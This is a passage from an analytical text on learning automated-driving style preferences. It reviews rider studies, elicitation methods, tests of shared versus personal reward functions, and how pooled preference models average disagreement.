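Passengers notice a car's position in its lane as well as its gaps and speed. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) examines where a car should position itself on a winding country road. Participants steered a motion simulator while it controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their driving. The participants then experienced a replay of their own driving and three automated styles, in dry and rainy conditions. The passive style took bends gently and moved away from oncoming lorries, the "rail" style kept to the centre of the lane, and the sporty style cut corners and accelerated harder.

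On average, participants rated the passive style most comfortable, at 8.4 out of 10, followed by the rail style at 7.9, their own recordings at 7.1 and the sporty style at 5.8. These averages come from the 32 people who finished. Another ten dropped out with motion sickness and may well have wanted an even gentler ride.

Participants may have rated the recordings low because the steering was uneven, rather than because they disliked their own style. People make small corrections as they steer, and a replay reproduces every one along with the driver's chosen line. Participants also considered the rail style, which copies nobody's driving, more reliable than their own recordings. To separate preference for a driving line from dislike of uneven steering, a researcher would have to extract each person's usual line through a bend and have the same smooth controller drive it.

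Only 18 per cent of participants clearly recognised their own recording, and 23 per cent saw no similarity. People were also poor at describing what affected them. Only 15 per cent noticed clear differences in how the styles reacted to oncoming lorries, yet in every style except the passive one, participants were significantly less relaxed when a lorry approached. Asking them in advance how far the car should move over would probably have missed this.

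Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, compared what 62 people said about their driving with measurements from an instrumented car on German roads. Of the 1,080 correlations they calculated between questionnaire scores and driving measures, 31 were significant at the 1 per cent level, and about 11 would be expected by chance. The largest correlation, 0.47, was between describing oneself as a risky driver and a wide spread of acceleration and braking. Most of the other significant correlations also involved acceleration or jerk, and few involved lane position or how drivers take bends. A questionnaire therefore gives some idea of how hard a person accelerates but almost none of where they like to be in the lane. It also measures how people drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven.

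### Trust, situation and the starting point

Trust could partly explain why some people want a car that drives more gently than they do, while others want one that drives as they do. Delmas and colleagues had 103 people read short descriptions of journeys that varied in road, weather and traffic, and say how fast they would drive and how fast a partially automated car should drive them. On average, they wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. This gap was largest among people with little trust in automated cars and almost disappeared among those with the most.

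A larger survey, Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), found the same pattern. Most of its 352 respondents wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did, while those who trusted the technology wanted one that drove like them. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to study trust under partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise it. They found that trust mattered both for the driving styles people preferred and for whether they took over.

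Both surveys asked people to imagine a ride, and asked each person only once, so they cannot show that someone who learns to trust a car will want it to go faster. People who enjoy speed might already be more trusting. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that passengers may accept more aggressive driving as self-driving cars become common, but this is a conjecture. A developer would need to follow the same riders over time to test it.

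How comfortable people are with a driving style also depends on the situation. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people continuously rated their comfort while riding with a calm or a dynamic style, with and without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference in the calm style but caused the worst discomfort in the dynamic one. Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after seeing it brake in good time for the pedestrian, and comfort generally rose after the car had stopped. A preference measured on an empty road could therefore be wrong for a busy one, and seeing the car handle one event well may change how a person judges the rest of the ride.

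People's answers also depend on the style they start from. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) studied 17 Porsche employees who commuted for a week in south-western Germany with a system that controls speed but not steering. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or once every 1.7 minutes, and recorded a spoken explanation each time. Just over half of the interventions reflected personal preference.

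Most of these drivers wanted to go faster. About 85 per cent of their speed adjustments on straight roads were increases, and at roundabouts, requests for more speed outnumbered requests for less by about nine to one. This may still be consistent with the simulator studies, because the system obeys the speed limit and starts slowing down before a lower limit begins. If a car is already gentler than a person wants, that person will ask for more speed, even if they want a gentler ride than their own driving. The commuters may also have wanted more speed because they knew their route and the system, and were still steering. In preliminary tests, people new to the system used it more cautiously and had to get used to it before they corrected its style.

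The commuters differed from one another too. Two of the 17 never raised the set speed above the limit, and six made over 80 per cent of the requests for the car to slow down later for a lower limit. Schwager and colleagues point out that commuters on different routes have different opportunities to intervene, so part of this variation may come from the roads.

None of these studies isolates the effect of realism. Basu and colleagues used a fixed screen, Schrum and colleagues and Haselberger and colleagues used simulators that move, and the Porsche drivers were on public roads, where a crash could have hurt them. But the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and driving styles. To find out how much realism matters, researchers would have to give the same people the same choice of styles in a simulator and on a road.

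### Five ways of asking

Engineers can learn about a rider's preferences in at least five ways. The table compares them.

| Method | What it measures | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How the person drives | An ordinary drive in a car with suitable sensors | It mixes taste with skill, haste and traffic |
| Rating after a ride | An overall opinion of one ride | One full ride per rating | People forget brief discomfort and use rating scales differently |
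| Pairwise comparison | Which of two rides the person prefers | Two rides or video clips per answer | A clip conveys no motion, and the answer does not show how strong the preference is |
| Question during the drive | Which manoeuvre the person wants next | A few interruptions | The person has to answer quickly and imagine the result |
| Takeover or pedal press | Dissatisfaction with what the car is doing now | Nothing extra, unless drivers explain each one | Many have other causes, and cautious newcomers may tolerate a style they dislike |

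The wording of a rating matters because a ride could be comfortable without resembling human driving, so Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) asked about comfort and naturalness separately in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*. People may also be rating something other than style. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred an automated system whose lane changes were quite different from their own. The researchers took this as a sign that people would rather not have to intervene, so the drivers may have been rating the work the system saved them more than its lane changes.

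Ratings given during a ride depend less on memory than ratings given afterwards. Haselberger and colleagues played a sound at fixed points on the road so that everyone rated the same bends and encounters with lorries. Continuous ratings also let researchers find the worst moment of a ride, which an overall score would hide. Cameras that read facial expressions would require no effort from the rider, but the title of the 2025 study indicates that they did not detect when people felt unsafe.

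Asking people to compare two rides avoids the problem that one person's 7 out of 10 may be another person's 5. Comparisons are slow to collect if people have to experience both rides, so it helps to ask only when the answer is likely to change what the car does. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, do this during the drive. Their program estimates how much the person's answer would improve the next action, on average, and asks only if that improvement exceeds a threshold.

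In the lorry example, suppose the software considers risk weights of −5 and −30 equally likely. Without asking, its best choice is to brake late, with an average reward of 0. If it asks whether the rider would rather ease off early or pass, and the answer is always right, it can pass when the weight is −5 (a reward of 2.95) and ease off when it is −30 (a reward of −1.7). Asking therefore raises the average reward to about 0.63. If riders make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the gain drops to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would ask only riders who answer reliably.

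In an online driving simulation with 22 people, this method asked an average of about eight questions. For participants who cared more about speed than lane choice, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by about 8 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when the program asked random questions. But participants had stated a preferred speed beforehand and were told to answer consistently. The results show that the program can recover a stated preference, but the study did not test whether people would enjoy a real ride at that speed. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may not be able to answer immediately in city traffic.

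Takeovers come from real rides and take the developer almost no effort to record, but they are hard to interpret. With each Porsche driver weighted equally, 54 per cent of interventions were about personal preference, 28 per cent were responses to traffic that the system was not designed to handle, and 12 per cent corrected faulty map or sensor data. A program that treated every intervention as a personal preference would be wrong almost half the time. The drivers' spoken explanations solved this problem, but few customers would be willing to give one every 1.7 minutes.

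Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.60), so frequent takeovers are a useful warning even when their causes are unclear. A lack of takeovers is weaker evidence of satisfaction. Adjustments to how the car followed other vehicles made up just over 1 per cent of interventions, but this count left out changes to the gap setting. A driver who chose a longer gap early on would have had little reason to use the pedals afterwards.

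### A protocol for one rider

A developer can combine these methods to find out how one person wants to be driven. The protocol below uses a recording to choose which rides to offer, then blind comparisons to learn which one the person prefers. It draws on the experiments above but is untested as a whole.

1. Record the person driving for about half an hour in three situations: following a lorry on a motorway, coming up behind a slower car that they could pass, and braking for a junction.
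2. Create three versions of each situation, one matching the person's own driving, one gentler and one brisker. Vary only headway in the first situation, speed and readiness to pass in the second, and the start of braking in the third. Use the same smooth controller for every version, and keep all of them within a fixed safety limit.
3. Give the person about ten minutes of practice rides that do not count, and ask how much they trust the car.
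4. Present every possible pair of versions within each situation, which makes nine pairs, or 18 rides of about 90 seconds each. Let a computer choose the order, so that neither the rider nor the staff know which version is which. After each pair, ask which ride the person would rather have every day.
5. At the end, ask which rides the person thought were copies of their own driving. If they identify most of them, repeat the comparisons with a better disguise.
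6. Run the same nine pairs again within a few days, with the order of the two rides reversed in each pair.

Half-second steps are a reasonable start for headway. A person who usually follows at 1.5 seconds would compare 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, if 1.0 is within the safety limit. The rides take 27 minutes in total. Riders should have breaks and be able to stop at any time, because many people felt sick in the simulator study of steering.

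The repeat session shows whether a person answers consistently. Someone who guesses every time has a 2 per cent chance of giving the same answer for at least eight of the nine pairs, and a 9 per cent chance for at least seven, so eight matches are good evidence of a stable preference. Reversing the order of the rides in each pair exposes people who favour whichever comes first, because their answers will change. A developer should also look for circular answers within a situation, such as preferring gentle to own, own to brisk and brisk to gentle. Someone who guesses gives circular answers a quarter of the time.

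If there are few matches, the versions may be too similar for the person to tell apart, and the developer should try larger steps. If the person consistently chooses the gentlest or the briskest version, the range was too narrow, and the developer should add a more extreme version, within the safety limit, and compare it with the current favourite. Preferences may also differ between situations. Someone might want a longer gap behind a lorry but a quicker turn at a junction, and a car that averaged the two would not suit them in either situation.

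A third session, after a month of regular rides, tests whether preferences change with exposure. The developer should repeat the question about trust and check whether any changed answers all shift in the same direction. Four changes towards brisker rides and none towards gentler ones suggest a real shift, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For a single rider, this result is only a reason to test again. The same pattern across 50 riders would be strong evidence that preferences change with experience and that a style fitted in the first week needs updating.

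On a public road, the two rides in a pair will never meet exactly the same traffic. The developer can reduce the differences by using the same stretch of road at the same time of day and repeating any pair in which another vehicle cut in or braked hard. A test track gives more control, but riders know that nobody will pull out in front of them, so a track is better for comparing braking and cornering than for finding out how much room they want in traffic. Nine answers show which way a person wants each habit changed, but not by how much, and fitting a personal policy to them requires additional methods.

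## Testing whether one reward fits everyone

If people share a driving reward, a reward learned from everyone should predict one person's choices about as well as a reward learned from that person alone. A researcher can test this by fitting one shared reward to a group of drivers and a personal reward to each driver, then comparing their predictions on new drives. The drives must be new because the personal rewards have more weights in total, so they will nearly always fit the training data better, even if every driver has the same taste.

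The usual score is the probability a reward assigns to what the driver actually did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. In the lorry example, suppose half the drivers have a risk weight of −5 and the other half −30. A single weight fitted to both groups is about −17 and scores 33 per cent, no better than guessing among the three manoeuvres. Using each driver's own weight scores 41 per cent. Although the two groups weigh risk very differently, personal rewards predict only moderately better because every driver is somewhat inconsistent.

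Personal weights also contain estimation errors. As a rule of thumb, fitting k weights to n independent choices lowers the average log-probability of new choices by about k/(2n). In the example, knowing each driver's true weight raises the log-probability by 0.22, so a personal reward with seven adjustable weights would need about 16 choices to break even with the shared one. If the drivers were more alike and the gain were only 0.022, it would need about 160.

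### One hundred vehicles on US Highway 101

Huang and colleagues compared personal rewards with a shared one, using recordings of a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m. They randomly selected 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and took 50 five-second windows from each vehicle's recording, which lasted 50 to 70 seconds. For each vehicle, they fitted a personal reward to 35 randomly chosen windows and tested it on the other 15. They fitted the shared reward to 150 windows from 20 vehicles and tested it on the same windows as the personal rewards.

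Every reward had seven adjustable weights, for speed, comfort, risk and the braking forced on others. In each window, the researchers took the three candidate trajectories the reward made most probable and measured how far the closest one ended from where the driver actually ended up.

| Model | Mean error in training windows | Mean error in test windows |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rewards | 1.57 m | 2.07 m |
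| Shared reward | 2.23 m | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and lane changing | – | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | – | 4.99 m |

The 0.62-metre difference between personal and shared rewards in the test windows was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the shared reward still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that personal rewards made over assuming constant speed. Most drivers gave a high weight to reducing risk ahead and behind, and they differed more on speed, comfort and the effect on others. Huang and colleagues conclude that a shared reward can capture common preferences, while personal rewards also capture the differences between drivers.

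The error measure is lenient because a reward that ranks the driver's actual choice third scores as well as one that ranks it first, whereas a planner carries out only its first choice. The candidates are also coarsely spaced. Their final speeds differ in steps of 1 m/s, so neighbouring candidates in the same lane are 2.5 metres apart after five seconds. The advantage of the personal rewards is about a quarter of that distance.

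### Overlapping windows

The paper's figures imply that the training and test windows overlap. Fifty non-overlapping five-second windows would need 250 seconds of driving, and these recordings last about 70 seconds at most. If the windows are evenly spaced, each starts 0.9 to 1.3 seconds after the previous one and shares roughly four of its five seconds with it. After a random split, about nine in ten test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set, and nearly all overlap with at least one training window. The test therefore consists mostly of driving that was already used to learn the personal rewards.

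Despite this overlap, the error of the personal rewards rose by 0.49 metres from training to test. It would probably rise further on new driving, and another 0.62 metres would cancel their advantage. The published figures cannot show whether it would rise that much.

Removing the overlap would not be enough, because all of a vehicle's windows come from the same minute of dense traffic, at an average speed of 9 to 13 m/s. If a driver spent that minute stuck in a slow lane, the learned weights may reflect driving in that lane, regardless of how they prefer to drive on other days.

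The shared reward was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on only 150 windows, compared with 3,500 across the personal rewards, and at least 80 of the 100 test drivers contributed nothing to it. With more drivers in training, its test error would probably settle between its current training error of 2.23 metres and its current test error of 2.68 metres. That is still above the personal rewards' 2.07 metres, so more data alone would probably not close the gap.

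Part of the gap may come from missing features. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison without the feature for braking forced on others. The error rose by 0.13 metres for the personal rewards and by 0.73 metres for the shared reward, so the gap roughly doubled, to 1.21 metres. The drivers and test windows were the same, so the gap did not grow because people differed more. Personal weights apparently make up for some of what a missing feature would explain. The reward also lacks features such as an approaching exit or a blocked view of the road, and adding them might shrink the gap below the original 0.62 metres.

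The gap also depends on how the software predicts the movements of other vehicles. In the main test, it replayed their recorded movements unless the car got in their way. When it had to forecast those movements, as a real car does, the gap fell to 0.41 metres. Personal rewards had the smaller error in every variant tested, which is some evidence that they capture real differences between drivers, but every variant seems to have used the same overlapping windows.

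### A fair split

A fair test never splits a single drive between training and testing. The researcher records each person on several days, fits the personal reward to some of those days and tests it on the others. The shared reward should be fitted to everyone's training days, including those of the person being tested, so that both rewards use the same data from that person.

The highway recordings contain only one pass per vehicle, so the best available split is by blocks of time. In a 60-second recording, the researcher could train on the first 40 seconds, discard the next five and test on the last 15. This removes the overlap between training and test data but leaves the traffic much the same in both. To check how much the traffic matters, the researcher could predict each driver's choices using the reward fitted to the car directly behind, which met similar conditions. If that reward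 predicts as well as the driver's own, the personal rewards reflect the traffic rather than the driver.

The results should be compared driver by driver. Windows from one recording resemble each other, so treating 1,500 test windows as independent would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. An average can also hide that a few unusual drivers account for most of the gain. Even if personal rewards did better in a fair test, the result would be about how people drive, and blind ratings of people's own driving suggest that they may want something else as passengers.

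### Ten people with similar weights

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, however, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) learned very similar reward weights for ten people. Each person answered 150 questions comparing pairs of clips from a simple driving simulator. The reward had four features: staying in the lane, speed, keeping a straight heading and avoiding collisions. The researchers say the similarity is consistent with an earlier experiment that chose its questions one at a time.

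Two people differed slightly on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest this could reflect a more aggressive style, though their weights for these two people were also more uncertain. The second person may simply have disagreed about whether the cars touched in the clip.

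The method can detect disagreement. When the same ten people compared clips of a robot throwing an object towards two baskets, their preferences fell into four groups. Some preferred the green basket but accepted the red one, for example, while others preferred the red. However, Biyik and colleagues report in their later account of the experiment that participants could choose either basket, whereas in the driving task they were told to aim for safe and efficient driving. People following the same instruction will give similar answers even if they would normally drive differently.

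The choice of features and questions also made people more likely to agree. None of the four features measures headway, acceleration or jerk, so two people who want very different gaps or braking could get the same weights. The researchers drew the clips from randomly generated manoeuvres, and their algorithm started by allowing any combination of weights up to a fixed overall size, including combinations that reward collisions. Many of the most informative early questions therefore rule out rewards that hardly anyone has. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) expects users to answer one question from a later version of the simulator the same way. In that question, another car cuts in and the user chooses between moving forwards and backwards.

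Short clips add to the problem. A few seconds are enough to show a crash or a car leaving its lane, but someone who dislikes following a lorry closely may object only after several minutes.

Ten people are also a small sample. If two out of ten have a more aggressive attitude to collisions, the share in the population could plausibly be from 3 to 56 per cent. The participants were aged 18 to 53, so they were less alike than the students in some other simulator studies, but the study was not designed to represent drivers in general. It supports a shared reward for staying on the road and avoiding other cars, but provides very little evidence about whether people agree on following distance, comfort or overtaking.

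### Similar weights and different preferences

Comparing weights is a poor way to decide whether two people agree. A common way to compare them is alignment, the cosine of the angle between two sets of weights. It equals 1 when the sets have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Bıyık and Sadigh use it to check how well their method recovers the known weights of simulated users.

In the lorry example, one driver has weights of +1 for speed, −1 each for acceleration and jerk, and −15 for risk. Another has the same weights except for −30 on risk. Their alignment is

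(1 + 1 + 1 + 450) / (√228 × √903) = 0.998

The two drivers appear to agree almost perfectly, but the first driver's best option is to brake late and the second's is to ease off early. Risk dominates both sets of weights, so alignment barely reflects that the second driver gives up twice as much speed for the same reduction in risk. Because everyone wants to avoid a crash, a large weight on avoiding collisions would likewise make all drivers appear similar, even if the ratios that determine style varied widely.

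Very different weights can also produce the same driving. Suppose every candidate trajectory in a set of recordings has equal values for acceleration and jerk. A weight of −3 on acceleration and 0 on jerk then predicts the same choices as 0 on acceleration and −3 on jerk. Because of small differences in its starting point or the data, a learning program could assign the first pair to one driver and the second to another. An engineer might then conclude that the first driver dislikes hard braking and the second dislikes jolts.

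The two rewards would favour different manoeuvres only in a new situation. With a weight of +1 on speed and −15 on risk, the first driver's reward favours braking late behind the lorry and the second driver's favours easing off early, because the two manoeuvres have the same acceleration but different jerk. Testing on more of the same recordings would not reveal this difference, so the test drives need to include situations in which the features vary independently.

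A reward with no preferred value can also make different people look alike. Two drivers on an empty road, one at 100 km/h and the other at 120, may both hold their speed. If the reward has a weight on speed but no preferred speed, it gives them much the same weights and misses the difference. Bıyık tested this limitation with a robot that plays a version of mini-golf. A linear reward could favour hard or soft shots, and shots to the left or the right, but not a moderate speed or angle. After 15 comparisons per person, the linear reward predicted 62 per cent of ten users' answers, compared with 74 per cent for a more flexible reward that could favour values in the middle.

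Researchers should therefore compare the choices that two people's rewards predict in varied, unseen situations. If both rewards predict the same manoeuvre nearly every time, the two people can share a reward for those situations, even if their weights differ. If the predictions differ, researchers should check them against the people's actual choices, because both sets of weights may contain errors.

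### One driver in different situations

A single reward may not fit even one driver. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, recorded one person in a simulator following a car through nine scenarios, 30 times each. The driver's speed varied considerably even between runs of the same scenario. They trained on 25 runs of each scenario and tested on the other five.

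One study compared using a single set of reward weights for a driver with using a distribution of weights. The researchers fitted separate weights to each three-second segment of driving and grouped the segments into steady following, unsteady following and free driving. To predict a new drive, the model drew weights at random from the distribution for the current traffic. Its errors were 1.43 m/s in speed and 0.56 m/s² in acceleration, compared with 1.88 m/s and 0.77 m/s² for the single set of weights.

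Ozkan and colleagues interpret the single set of weights as describing the driver's average behaviour. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adjusting to the traffic, which a car should copy, and how much from allowing for the driver's inconsistency, which it need not. The study also had only one driver, so it cannot show how common either pattern is.

Comparing shared and personal rewards can mislead if people's weights depend on the traffic. A personal reward fitted to one minute of driving has to suit only that minute's traffic, while a shared reward has to suit every situation with the same weights. The personal reward could therefore fit better even if everyone adapted to traffic in the same way. Before concluding that people differ, a researcher should try a shared reward whose weights depend on the traffic.

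Traffic may also explain some of the groups that researchers find among drivers. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, learned rewards for 42 drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They divided speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead into five ranges each and gave every combination its own weight, so a reward could favour, for example, a medium gap at a medium speed. They then sorted drivers with similar weights into four groups.

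One group favours high speeds and short gaps, and two favour moderate speeds but differ in the gaps they keep. The fourth favours low speeds and short gaps, which Sheng and colleagues say is usual in relatively heavy traffic. Its members may like driving that way, or they may commute at busy times. The grouping method also divides drivers into however many groups the researcher requests, even if their preferences vary smoothly, so finding four groups is not evidence that there are four kinds of driver.

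However, this study did check whether drivers stay in the same group across drives. The researchers predicted the groups of seven further drivers, using up to ten periods of car following for each, and compared each prediction with the group obtained from the driver's remaining data. At best they were right for six of the seven (85.7 per cent), and with fewer than six periods they were right for at most four. This is some evidence of lasting differences, though with only seven drivers the true success rate could be as low as 42 per cent. Some of the consistency could also come from drivers' usual routes and hours, which tend to persist too. The study did not compare the group rewards with a single shared reward, so it does not show that a car needs all four.

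### A checklist for claims about shared rewards

The table lists questions to ask about any claim that people do or do not share a driving reward. The highway study and the ten-person study each fall short on several of these questions, so although they reach opposite conclusions, neither refutes the other.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the training and test drives come from different days? | Personal rewards may reflect one day's traffic or mood, which exaggerates the differences between people. |
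| Did the shared reward learn from everyone's training drives? | It may do badly because it had too little data, which also exaggerates the differences. |
| Does a driver's own reward beat that of someone who drove in the same traffic? | The apparent difference may belong to the traffic. |
| Does the shared reward allow for changes in traffic? | A change that everyone makes in the same way can look like personal taste. |
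| Do the features cover gaps, comfort and preferred speed? | People can appear to agree because the reward cannot express how they differ. |
| Did people choose among several safe ways to drive? | Agreement may show only that nobody wants to crash. |
| Were people free to say what they liked? | A shared instruction can produce the agreement. |
| Do the researchers compare predicted choices as well as weights? | The weights may hide a real difference or suggest a false one. |
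| Do people give similar answers, or drive similarly, when tested again? | Random variation can pass for a difference in taste. |
| Do the participants vary in age, experience and driving habits? | The agreement may not extend beyond people like them. |

A developer should also measure how many drivers a personal reward helps and by how much. If it predicts driving much better for 10 drivers in 100 and hardly any better for the rest, a shared reward with an alternative for those 10 may work nearly as well as 100 personal ones. If it helps most drivers, and continues to on other days and in other traffic, the shared reward is averaging preferences that really differ.

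## What a shared reward does with disagreement

When people disagree about driving style, a car with a shared reward can end up driving in a compromise style, the majority's preferred style, or a style nobody wants. The outcome depends on how much people mind not getting their favourite style, which features the reward contains, and whether engineers fit it to recordings or to comparisons. Two invented cases, each with 100 riders, illustrate the range.

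### Following at 1.2 or 2.4 seconds

Suppose 60 riders want a headway of 1.2 seconds and 40 want 2.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, those are gaps of 36 and 72 metres. The engineer has to choose one headway, h, and assumes that each rider's reward falls with the square of the distance from the headway they want. The average reward is then

−0.6 × (h − 1.2)² − 0.4 × (h − 2.4)² = −(h − 1.68)² − 0.35

The shared reward is highest at a following gap of 1.68 seconds, the mean of the 100 preferences. The median, 1.2 seconds, would be the best choice if dissatisfaction grew in proportion to the distance from a driver's preferred gap instead of the square of that distance. A gap of 1.8 seconds, halfway between the two groups, would minimize the dissatisfaction of the least satisfied driver.

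Squared loss gives small misses almost no penalty, but real riders may be less forgiving. Suppose they accept any headway within 0.3 seconds of their favourite and reject everything else. A headway of 1.68 seconds then suits nobody, because it is too long for the 60, who accept at most 1.5 seconds, and too short for the 40, who want at least 2.1. The best the car can do is satisfy the 60. But if people tolerate 0.6 seconds either way, 1.8 seconds is just acceptable to all 100, while 1.68 is still too short for the 40. A developer therefore needs to measure both people's favourite headway and how much deviation from it they will tolerate. Gouy and colleagues define preferred headway as a range, which allows for this tolerance.

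Learning from recordings can produce the same average. If the reward includes headway and its square as features, a maximum-entropy fit reproduces the mean and variance of the recorded headways. The maximum-entropy distribution with that mean and variance is normal, with its peak at 1.68 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.59. The planner would choose 1.68 seconds, a headway that none of the 100 drivers kept. If each range of headways had its own weight instead, as in Sheng and colleagues' study of drivers in Ann Arbor, the reward would have two peaks, and the planner would choose the higher one, at 1.2 seconds.

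Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) say in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* that a single cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) fitted to several drivers represents their average behaviour. They tested this on 2,000 artificial trajectories, in which a simulated agent followed a target while limiting its control effort. The ratio of the weights on these two aims was about 4 in one group of trajectories and 0.4 in the other. A single cost function predicted new trajectories with an average error of 5.6 centimetres, while using a separate function for each group gave an error of 1.0 centimetre. Separate functions would probably help less with real drivers, because the simulated agents never made mistakes and the two groups had very different weights.

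### Overtaking or staying behind

In the second case, 55 riders want to overtake a lorry and 45 want to stay behind it. The car could also take a hesitant half-measure, such as closing up on the lorry and waiting for a larger opening in the passing lane. If each rider's first choice is worth 1, their last choice 0 and the half-measure 0.6, the average value is 0.55 for overtaking, 0.45 for staying behind and 0.6 for the half-measure. The half-measure therefore wins, although it is nobody's first choice. Compared with overtaking, it is worth 0.4 less to each of the 55 riders and 0.6 more to each of the 45.

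If the compromise is worth only 0.2, it has the lowest average, and the majority's preferred option is chosen. The compromise has the highest average only if it is worth more than 0.55. A shared reward that correctly averages people's values therefore leads to a compromise only when people value the compromise highly enough.

In the lorry example, averaging the riders' weights gives a compromise with fairly small losses. If half the riders have a risk weight of −5 and half have −30, the average is −17.5 and the planner brakes late, which is both groups' second choice. The bolder riders lose 0.45 in reward compared with passing, and the more cautious riders lose 0.8 compared with easing off early. The cautious riders would lose 2.1 if the car passed.

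This calculation assumes that one unit of reward means the same to everybody. Doubling all of a cautious rider's weights would leave their ranking of the three manoeuvres unchanged but double their influence on the average. The combined risk weight, relative to speed, would become about −21.7, and the planner would ease off early. An engineer who averages personal rewards therefore has to choose a convention for scaling them, such as giving everyone's weights the same overall size.

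### Averaging rewards and averaging actions

To average rewards, an engineer scores each candidate manoeuvre for every rider, averages the scores and has the planner pick the manoeuvre with the highest average. To average actions, the engineer finds the manoeuvre each rider would choose and takes the mean of the steering and speed. The results can be very different. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, and 55 riders want the car to change lanes while 45 want it to stay where it is, averaging their actions moves the car 1.9 metres sideways and leaves it straddling the lane marking next to the lorry.

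All 100 riders would reject that. If they all prefer some other available manoeuvre, that manoeuvre has a higher average reward, so averaging their rewards would never select the one they reject. But it is easy to average actions by mistake. A program trained to copy recorded steering with the smallest squared error will predict the mean of what drivers did in that situation, even if half of them went one way and half the other. The engineer can avoid this by having the program predict several distinct manoeuvres with a probability for each, or by learning a reward and having a planner choose the manoeuvre.

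With squared loss on the following gap, both methods give 1.68 seconds, so a test on car following alone would not reveal the problem. The problem appears when an unacceptable choice lies between the acceptable ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a motorway merge, where a conservative driver tends to let the approaching car go first and an aggressive driver tends to go ahead of it. Averaging these choices could put both cars in the same place at the same time.

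### Vote shares and strength of feeling

Engineers usually can't average people's rewards directly, because they only have people's choices between rides. When they fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices, the fitted reward difference between two rides depends on how often each is chosen over the other. If 60 people always choose ride A and 40 always choose ride B, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. It would be the same whether the 40 found ride B only slightly better or ride A made them all sick.

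Suppose brisk cornering is worth an extra 0.1 to 80 riders, while the other 20 get motion sickness and lose 1. Riders lose 0.12 on average. But they vote 80 to 20 for brisk cornering, so its fitted reward is 1.39 higher than that of gentle cornering. The planner then corners briskly every time, as it would after a vote of 51 to 49. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar effect in language models, where strong optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour.

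People's inconsistency can help a shared reward reflect how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so those who care more choose their favourite more reliably. If 60 people prefer ride A by 0.2 and 40 prefer ride B by 3, the first group chooses A 55 per cent of the time and the second chooses B 95 per cent of the time. Ride A then wins only 35 per cent of the pooled answers, and the fitted reward favours ride B by 0.62, in line with the minority's stronger preference.

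This works only when people answer inconsistently. If the 60 prefer ride A by 3 and the 40 prefer ride B by 10, almost everyone answers consistently, and the fitted reward favours ride A by 0.29 even though the average preference favours ride B by 2.2. The method also depends on inconsistent answers being a sign of indifference. A rider who cares a lot but was looking at their phone during one of the rides will seem indifferent.

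Gölz and colleagues describe the single reward as belonging to a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's answers. They measure the harm as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the learned behaviour provides, in the worst possible population. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the reliability coefficient β is 5, someone choosing between their best and worst options picks the better one 99 per cent of the time. Even so, if each person makes only one comparison, the distortion is at least 2.5 for any method, so for some populations the learned behaviour provides at most about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that drivers come close to it. A car company could also do better than this bound by recording which rider gave each answer, because many repeated comparisons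 by one person reveal how strong their preferences are.

Comparisons can also lead to a different headway than recordings of the same people do. Suppose the 60 and the 40 compare headways of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 seconds and always answer consistently. The fitted reward falls by 0.27 with each step up in headway. If the features are again headway and its square, the fitted reward is a straight line, so a planner free to choose any headway will take the shortest one allowed, rather than the 1.68 seconds that the recordings gave. The developer can avoid this by including headways shorter than anyone wants in the comparisons.

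### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

With more than two options, the result also depends on which options people compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study data with hidden context, where something that affects the answers, such as who is answering, is missing. They prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the options by Borda count, which is each option's average chance of winning against another option. The proof assumes unlimited answers, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward that can take any value for each option.

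Halpern and colleagues give a short derivation. At the best fit, an option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

average over b of 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))) = share of comparisons that a wins

The left-hand side increases with R(a), so an option that wins a larger share of its comparisons must have a higher reward.

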